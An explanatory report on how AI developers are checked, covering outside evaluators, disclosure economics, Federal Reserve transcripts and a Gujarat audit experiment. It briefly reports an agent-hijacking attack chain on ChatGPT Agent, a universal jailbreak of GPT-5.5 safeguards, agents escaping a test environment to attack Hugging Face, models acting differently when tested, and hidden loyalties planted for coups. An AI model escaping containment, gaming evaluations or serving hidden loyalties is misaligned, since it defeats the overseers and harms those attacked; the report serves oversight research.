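# Transparency, Public Metrics and Distributed Verification in AI Oversight

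## Who checks AI developers, and who can see the checking

Oversight of AI developers means checking what companies claim about the AI systems they build and about their own conduct, and deciding what to do when a claim turns out to be false. It focuses on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their claims are mostly about safety and security, for example that a model will refuse to help a hacker or that nobody can steal the model's files.

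Outsiders can confirm little of this, because most of the evidence sits inside the companies. Some proposals would increase transparency, which means making information about a developer or an overseer available to people who do not control it. Others would introduce distributed verification, in which several parties that do not answer to one another can each check the same claim. Under centralised oversight, one body or the developer itself does the checking and decides how to act on the results. Transparency alone does not make information true, since a company can publish false statements. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control, and it requires someone with the necessary access and skill.

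### The verifiers

A developer's own staff see the most, because they can test a model while it is still in training, read internal records and question the engineers. But few of them may work full time on safety. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources and identified 373 people who did so at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. A columnist requested the count for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* after the companies declined to supply figures. The firm counted broadly but probably still missed people, so the true number could be higher or lower. Three of the companies said the count was too low but gave no number of their own.

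Internal checking is weak because the checkers work for the company that wants to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release date holds. The paper is the fullest survey of outside checking used in this report. It also argues for more auditing, and several of its contributors work for organisations that would carry it out.

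Government institutes are further removed from the products they test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Both test models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so the company chose which finding to report.

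The best known of the non-profits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, it tests what AI systems can do without a person directing each step, and whether they undermine tests or safeguards. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. These groups can publish as far as their agreements with developers allow.

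An audit is a structured check of claims or practices against a stated standard, by someone outside the team responsible for them. Those who check AI developers are not necessarily auditors in this sense. As the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records, METR corrected the impression that it had "audited" GPT-4 and Claude, and described that work as informal pilots. It has since moved closer to auditing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a risk assessment of a company, with deeper access than earlier projects had, that METR could repeat periodically instead of waiting for each new model.

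Commercial firms also do this work. Accenture tests safeguards for Anthropic, and conventional security auditors examine some developers' data protection. A commercial verifier sees what its contract allows, and the client may decide who sees the result. In February 2025, the US government authorised Scale AI, whose main business was providing training data for AI, to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that developers could choose whether to share their scores with the government's own institute.

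What these outsiders can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, a tester sends a model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Access to training data, source code, internal logs and staff is separate, because these are not part of the model. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. The deepest arrangements they knew of added written reasoning, model versions with fewer safeguards, some private documents and assurances, and one staff interview.

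None of these outside verifiers can fine a developer or block a release. They can warn the company, and sometimes the public.

### How many check, and how much outsiders see

The number of independent verifiers can vary separately from the visibility of their work, although debates about oversight often treat "distributed" and "open" as the same thing.

| | Outsiders see little | Outsiders see much |
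|---|---|---|
| **One body checks** | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | UK AI Security Institute (the nearest case; it publishes only part of its work) |
| **Several independent bodies check** | Evaluators under confidential contracts | Groups that grade companies' published safety policies |

In late 2025, OpenAI's safety committee had four members and could ask the company to delay a model until it met certain safety conditions. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) profiled its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made his oversight a key condition of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. According to Zimo's *On može zaustaviti AI*, a Croatian report of the same interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to request a delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it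 has.

Adding verifiers does not solve this if each works in private, because the public may see none of the findings the developer receives. AI evaluators almost always sign confidential contracts negotiated individually with the developer, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

A single public body that published everything would be both centralised and open. No AI overseer clearly fits that description. AISI comes closest because it shares more about its methods and findings than other government evaluators do, though Brundage and colleagues describe what it shares as limited.

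AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index are both distributed and open. Each grades the safety policies that companies publish, so a reader who doubts a grade can check it against the same documents. The AI Safety Index also draws on experts' judgement, which is harder to retrace. These checks are limited in depth because the groups, as far as they have disclosed, have used little non-public information. A company with a good policy and poor practice could therefore score well.

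Outside testing can also be only partly visible. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, may mention an outside test but give almost no detail about its conditions. Several evaluators have therefore adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's disclosure for OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release, and SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit, but it got only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A reader who knows about the four days has reason to trust the result less than one who knows only that SecureBio tested the model.

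### Disclosure, verification and enforcement

One body can publish a developer's safety claim (disclosure), another can check it against independent evidence (verification), and a third can have the authority to act on the result (enforcement). Financial reporting works roughly this way. A company publishes its accounts, a private auditor examines them, and public authorities set the rules and punish breaches. Brundage and colleagues want a similar division for AI, with system cards in place of accounts.

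In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that keep ordinary users from getting dangerous help with hacking. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around them. OpenAI then said that it had addressed the problem, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. AISI was unable to run proper tests on that version, and nothing obliged OpenAI to delay the release until it could. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, while allowing that it might well have.

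Enforcement can also precede any public standard. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of fears about hacking, and officials approved early customers one at a time. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had not defined what would make a model safe to release. Outsiders therefore had no criterion for judging the decision.

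Courts can also check AI developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Verification also needs a claim precise enough to check. Outside evaluators mostly measure what models can do and seldom verify a developer's specific claims. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly because companies tend to be vague about how effective their safeguards are.

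### Gamed measures and paying clients

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people stand to gain from moving it. Public metrics, the published numbers that people use to compare systems or companies, are clearly vulnerable to this. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it.

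Audits can also become less reliable when the auditor follows a fixed checklist, because the company learns to satisfy the list. AI auditors face a further problem that accountants do not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The client-pays conflict is the pressure on a verifier whose income depends on the company it checks. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting to it. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. They add that such incentives can cause harm without outright fraud, since research on financial auditing finds that they tilt results towards management.

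AI evaluators can face this pressure even when the companies they evaluate don't pay them. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and that AI companies have given it model access and free usage. It says it takes no other payment from them, but has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows and restricted access.

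Accenture's position is more clearly commercial. Anthropic pays for Accenture's safety work, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic has said pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. Brundage and colleagues also discuss insurers and industry levies as possible sources of funding, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

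The sector is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had 20 staff when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in early 2024, and still had fewer than 50 in October 2026. Its funding grew much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments for the preceding six months. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

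Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is, "as always", money. Money explains only part of METR's difficulty, because Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers even with the new funds. Some tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that for a harder hacking benchmark he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

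### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 outside assessment in the United States rested largely on company promises. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. Six technology companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI named four organisations in November, but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms far narrower than Altman's promise. Evaluators with a few dozen staff were dealing with companies that employed thousands and had raised tens of billions of dollars. California had enacted two laws on private verifiers, while the federal FRONTIER Act, which contains a similar scheme, was still a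 bill in October. The European Union's code of practice requires outside evaluation where a company can find qualified assessors, but signing the code is voluntary. President Trump praised the industry's "self-policing", but in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own safety rules.

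## What transparency protects against, and what it costs

The most obvious reason to want transparency from AI developers is that a company can break a safety promise with little consequence if outsiders can't see it do so. Secrecy also makes several other harms easier, though more openness doesn't prevent all of them. Openness also has drawbacks, such as less frank discussion, which economists have measured at the US Federal Reserve.

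### Harms that secrecy makes easier

A company that wants customers and regulators to trust its model has a reason to overstate the model's safety. If only the company has the evidence, it is unlikely to be caught. It can also make claims too vague to disprove, such as that it tested the model thoroughly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes that developers instead make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and argument. For example, a developer could replace "Our model is secure," which is too vague to qualify, with "Our model refuses 99% of the requests in this test set," which others can check by running the test.

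The paper compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and engineering practice more than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety. For AI it suggests audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents, logs that let an investigator trace an accident, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. It also recommends that governments fund computing power for academics, who otherwise could not repeat a company's experiments. Such checks could slow a race between companies, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals take precautions has a reason to skip its own. The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify some important claims, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give companies reasons to behave well.

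A company can also make a precise commitment and later drop it. If its safety policy is a dated public document, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and ask why a threshold changed. If the policy is internal, or the company overwrites the old version, the change may go unnoticed, and employees who object have nothing public to point to. A company that publishes its policy can still change it, and may have good reasons to, but it will probably have to explain the change.

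Developers know what a new model can do before anyone else does. If it finds software flaws much faster than earlier models, hospitals and banks need to know before it goes on sale or someone steals it, so that they have time to repair their systems. Harm can also begin inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

A few insiders might even use AI to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power illegally have so far needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work might not refuse. Leaders could build systems that are openly loyal to them personally, or someone could plant a hidden loyalty in a system that an army or ministry later uses. A small group might also have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning or weapons design.

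These routes to power call for different kinds of transparency. Published rules about whom a model obeys would expose an open loyalty. Outsiders would need to examine the model itself to find a hidden one, because conspirators would lie in their documents. Disclosing AI capabilities and how a company uses its computing power would warn others if one group were pulling far ahead. The argument is a forecast, and it depends on AI systems being able to replace large numbers of skilled and armed people. It is also a strong reason to have several independent verifiers, since a single overseer might be part of the plot.

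A more ordinary failure is capture, in which an overseer softens its judgement of a company to keep access, income or the prospect of a job. If the overseer works in private, as OpenAI's safety committee does, outsiders cannot compare its verdict with the evidence.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions sellers will reveal what they know about their products even if no law requires it.

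Suppose that many companies sell AI models, and that the models' safety is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it to buyers at no cost. If every company keeps quiet, buyers assume the average, 50. This underrates a company at 80, so it publishes its score, and so does every other company above 50. Buyers can now work out that the silent companies lie between 0 and 50, and they expect 25 from them. Companies between 25 and 50 therefore gain by publishing too. The average among the silent companies then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company at 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it works because buyers take silence as a sign of a low score.

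Disclosure stops early if publishing takes staff time or reveals secrets to rivals. If this loss is equivalent to 10 points, a company with score *t* breaks even when *t* − 10 equals the average score of the silent companies, *t*/2, so *t* = 20. Companies below 20 stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish a score of 2 from a score of 18. If the loss is 50 points or more, no company discloses anything.

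Buyers also have to understand that silence suggests a low score. Suppose companies stay silent when they score below *t*. If half of the buyers still treat a silent company as average, a company breaks even when its score *t* equals half of 50 plus half of *t*/2, which is about 33, so a third of the companies stay silent. Buyers also need to know that the company has a test result to withhold. If half of the companies never ran the safety test, and buyers cannot tell which ones, a company that ran it and scored below about 41 does better by posing as one that did not.

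Unverifiable scores do the most damage because a company with a true score of 5 can announce 95 as easily as a company with a true score of 95 can. Sensible buyers therefore ignore all the announcements and go back to assuming 50. Voluntary disclosure is useful to buyers only if the scores are verified.

AI developers meet these conditions poorly. Outsiders can rarely verify claims about safeguards or find out which tests a company has run, and few customers could interpret the results. Publishing some of the evidence would help competitors. Many buyers probably also care more about a model's capabilities than its safety, in which case a company loses little business by keeping quiet about it. The 1981 result explains why a company with good test results may publish them, but it gives little reason to expect companies with worse results to do the same.

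### What disclosure costs

Some secrets protect the public. If the UK's AISI had published the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, anyone could have used it before OpenAI repaired the safeguards. Benchmark designers likewise keep some test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives parallels from other fields. Voters may accept secrecy about national security to keep information from hostile countries, and investment funds resist publishing their holdings in real time because competitors could copy or anticipate their trades.

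Delaying disclosure can reduce this problem. The American rules on fund holdings that Prat discusses included a proposed lag, usually of 60 days, to stop such copying. A developer can also show sensitive evidence to a verifier who promises not to publish it. But some contracts give the developer a redaction right, which is the power to remove information from the verifier's public report. The developer can then cite security to remove a finding that is only embarrassing, and readers who haven't seen the finding can't judge whether the security concern is real.

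A duty to publish bad results can also discourage testing. In the example above, a company that says it has not tested its model gets the average rating of 50. If it runs the test and must publish the result, its score will also be 50 on average, so the test costs money and brings no expected gain in reputation. A company that suspects its model is worse than average has even more reason to avoid testing. Lawmakers can respond by requiring the test as well as publication, but they then have to specify which test, and the company will prepare for that one.

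The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more basic objection in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that deception destroys trust, and that transparency removes secrecy without removing deception. People who know the public will read everything they write may choose evasive or bland words, so openness can make their statements less honest. It can also overwhelm the public with unsorted information. O'Neill wanted people to trust those who deserve it, rather than simply to trust more, and for that they must be able to question a source and check its answers.

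Her examples came mostly from public services such as schools and hospitals. Her distinction between secrecy and deception doesn't fully hold for AI companies, because a company that alone holds the test results can use that secrecy to deceive people. Still, her argument is a good reason to judge a disclosure by whether someone can follow it up. A 200-page system card may be less useful than a short one whose main claim an outsider can test.

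Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a related criticism of algorithmic transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), arguing that people who see inside a system may still not understand it. Even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular result, and the system may have changed by the time anyone examines it. An organisation can also hide an important fact by releasing it among thousands of unimportant ones. Repeated disclosures may only make the public cynical if nobody has the power to act on them.

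Published model weights are an extreme example of the limits of transparency. Anyone can download the billions of numbers, but an ordinary user cannot tell from them whether the model would deceive its owner. Ananny and Crawford concluded that accountability requires people to examine the whole system, including the staff who run it and the institutions that use it, not only the algorithm. Their criticism is a reason not to treat publication as sufficient, but it does not show that the public would be better off with less disclosure, since researchers with the skill to interpret the material need access to it.

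### Showing actions and showing outcomes

Watching an expert more closely can make the expert's decisions worse, even when no rival or attacker is looking. Prat shows this with a small model, illustrated here with a fund manager.

The manager must bet on whether a market will rise or fall, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The manager is also equally likely to be good or bad, and neither the investor nor the manager knows which. A good manager's private information always points to a rise when one is coming, but is no better than a coin toss when a fall is coming. A bad manager's information is never better than a coin toss. The manager wants to look good because that brings future work.

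Suppose first that the investor sees only whether the bet paid off. The manager can look good only by succeeding, and so does best by following the private information. Averaged over good and bad managers, the bet succeeds 3/4 of the time before a rise and 1/2 of the time before a fall, or 5/8 of the time overall. A success also raises the investor's estimate of the probability that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5.

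If the investor can also see the bet, a manager who bets on a fall just before a rise must be bad, because a good one would have seen the rise coming. Betting on a rise just before a fall reveals nothing about a manager's ability, because good and bad managers are both guessing at that point. A bet on a rise is therefore always safer for the manager's reputation, regardless of any private information. All managers make that bet and succeed only half the time. Letting the investor see the bet leads to worse decisions and prevents the investor from learning which managers are good.

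This depends on how lopsided the manager's skill is. If a good manager could also recognise at least three out of four falls, managers would follow their information even with the investor watching, and the investor would gain from seeing the bets. Where the skill is lopsided, the investor has to commit in advance not to look at the bet. Once the manager has acted honestly, the investor always wants to look because the bet is informative, and a manager who expects the investor to look will not act honestly.

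Prat also finds that revealing people's actions is safer when outcomes are easy to see, because only the fear of visible failure deters conformity. He notes that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gave citizens no right to information about a decision until the government had carried it out. He cites as possible evidence a 1992 finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals watched the pension funds' strategies more closely. That fits his theory, but other differences between the funds could explain it.

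AI safety is an awkward case for this theory because outcomes are often invisible. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the evaluator who approved it may have been right or just lucky. An evaluator whose verdicts are public but rarely proved wrong may be tempted to say what people expect a competent evaluator to say. Publishing the test data with the verdict would reduce this temptation because other verifiers could find errors without waiting for an accident.

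### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Officials have long used a simpler version of the argument to defend closed meetings. In the Watergate case of 1974, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". An accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave economists a chance to test this claim.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did reuse the tapes, but first they typed out and archived almost every word. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned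 Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. The change came from outside and surprised most members, so it was unlikely to be a response to how the committee was already debating. Because of the five-year lag, members had more reason to worry about their reputations than about an immediate reaction in financial markets.

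Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the episode in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. Formal votes were little help because the committee valued consensus and voted almost unanimously. They relied instead on Meade's reading of the transcripts from 1989 to 1997, in which she noted whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. By the revised count in Meade (2005), voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%.

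Members voiced less disagreement after 1993. In the working-paper version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported an effect on opinions about both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal of where policy might go next. Their result supported Greenspan's warning. But the study compared average behaviour before and after one date, and the economy also changed in those years, which may have given members less to disagree about.

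Hansen and colleagues tried to address this problem and also tested for a benefit that the earlier study had not. If outsiders will judge members by their words, members have a reason to prepare better. The economists call this discipline and contrast it with conformity, the urge to blend in with the group.

The researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from preparation over the preceding weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted, with less of a script. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers in each part. They also used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, then measured how much of each member's contribution dealt with each topic.

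After 1993, members on average spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and cited 45% more numbers, but they made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The debate seems to have turned into a series of prepared speeches. However, some of the drop in statements could be an artefact, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

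The main test therefore compared members with one another. Someone new to the Fed has a reputation to make, while a veteran's abilities are already well known, so publication should affect newcomers more. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

*behaviour = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + a × experience + b × experience × (1 after October 1993, 0 before)*

The term for each meeting controls for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a recession. The key coefficient, *b*, measures how the link between experience and behaviour changed once members expected publication. The table gives the estimated change for a newer member relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before members expected publication.

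| Measure | Prepared discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Topics | closer to the committee average before, more distinctive after | narrower range |
| Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Publication seems to have led newer members to do more homework and bring more of their own material to the prepared part. On the same day, those members withdrew from the exchange in the live part and made safer remarks. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990, they found almost no such pattern, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already changing in this way.

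The evidence that publication led to fewer questions is stronger than the evidence that it suppressed disagreement. When Hansen and colleagues applied this design to Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement, the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Their estimate in the table is based on the topics members talked about, and it also lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. Because the design compares newcomers with veterans, it would not detect an increase in caution that was equal in both groups.

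To weigh discipline against conformity, the researchers measured influence. A member scored highly if colleagues later took up the topics he or she had raised, and higher still if those colleagues were influential themselves. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a topic can spread through a committee without improving its decisions, and the study did not test whether interest rates were set any better.

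Some of the argument may also have moved into private conversations, which transcripts would not record. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the Washington-based governors one by one in the week before a meeting and tell them which way he was leaning. Such conversations probably do not explain the findings, since the main results grew stronger when the researchers excluded those governors and looked only at the heads of the regional banks.

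For AI oversight, the Fed's experience supports publishing work that people prepare in advance, such as test methods, results and written reasons for a decision. It gives less support for publishing verbatim records of the meeting where a safety committee argues over whether to delay a launch. Newer Fed members asked fewer questions even though transcripts were published only after five years, so a committee that wants candid argument may need to keep the transcript private and publish its decision, its evidence and any written dissent.

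## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Publishing an audit report does little for outsiders if the client-pays conflict has distorted it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence of how much this conflict matters. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed how auditors were hired at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They then compared what the auditors reported with what the factories emitted.

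### Audits that cost less than the tests

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and its two most polluted industrial clusters. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to both the plant and the Board.

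The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But each plant still chose its auditor and paid the bill. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the study began that the audit results were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The plants that stayed under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile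 plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The Board gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the Board did not follow them up.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered the eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. The control group of 240 plants stayed under the old system, while the treatment group of 233 came under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

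The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept the assignment. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of an audit plus a small margin and did not depend on what the auditor found.

Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but in the first year the researchers attached no specific penalty to a bad result.

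In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The researchers scored each auditor on the gap between the reported and re-measured readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also needed independent readings from the control group. Late in the second year, they had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants in both groups. They did not warn the control plants' auditors that this might happen, and did not give the regulator the results.

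### What the auditors reported

The readings for suspended particulates, the fine solids and droplets in boiler smoke, showed the clearest signs of fabrication. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

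The colleges did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had been aiming for that point to spend as little as possible on filters, or if a regulator friendly to industry had set the limit where most plants already were. The colleges also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. Even at a plant with nothing to hide, it was probably cheaper for an auditor to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure.

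Plants knew the date of the audit but not of the re-check, so they might also have cut their emissions for the audit. However, plants in the treatment group knew their audit dates too, and most of the gap between the two sets of readings disappeared in that group.

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
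| Excess of auditors' compliance rate over the colleges', all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| The same excess, water pollutants | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
| The same excess, air pollutants | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |

The last three rows cover eight pollutants. In the control group, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. Duflo and colleagues treat this excess as the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The new rules cut it by about 80%. The negative figure for air means that auditors reported slightly fewer compliant air readings than the colleges did.

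The 28.8 points may not be the exact rate for all the control plants, because the researchers chose some of the plants for re-checking to cover auditors who worked in both groups. In 2010, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules, so the researchers could test whether the rules themselves changed reporting or the more honest firms had volunteered for the new system. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned it to than at one that had hired it, so the firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit.

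### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. They used standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary, to combine pollutants with different units. One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much organic waste is in water. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations in this measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading at those plants was 191, and the limit was 30.

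Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the legal limit were both small enough to be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up seem to have been the dirtiest, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still exceed the limit.

Extreme polluters had much more to fear from an accurate report than plants slightly over the limit did. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

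The result on emissions is less certain than the result on reporting. To keep a second, concurrent trial from affecting the estimate, the researchers used only plants outside that trial, at most 236 of the 473. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations. Much of the difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

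The researchers tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They caution that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and that the costs leave out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### A bundle of changes

Because every treatment plant got the whole package, the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone re-checks the readings. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the fee at the old level, the auditors could not have afforded the tests. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can pocket it or return some of it to the client.

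The trial offers weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and re-checks. In the treatment group, reported pollution had been falling gradually each season, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump in the control group. This suggests the pay made auditors more accurate, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and something else could have changed that year. Auditors in the control group also reported more accurately after the colleges re-checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. The trial offers no similar evidence on random assignment or the central pool by themselves.

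A two-year trial also cannot show whether the improvement would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

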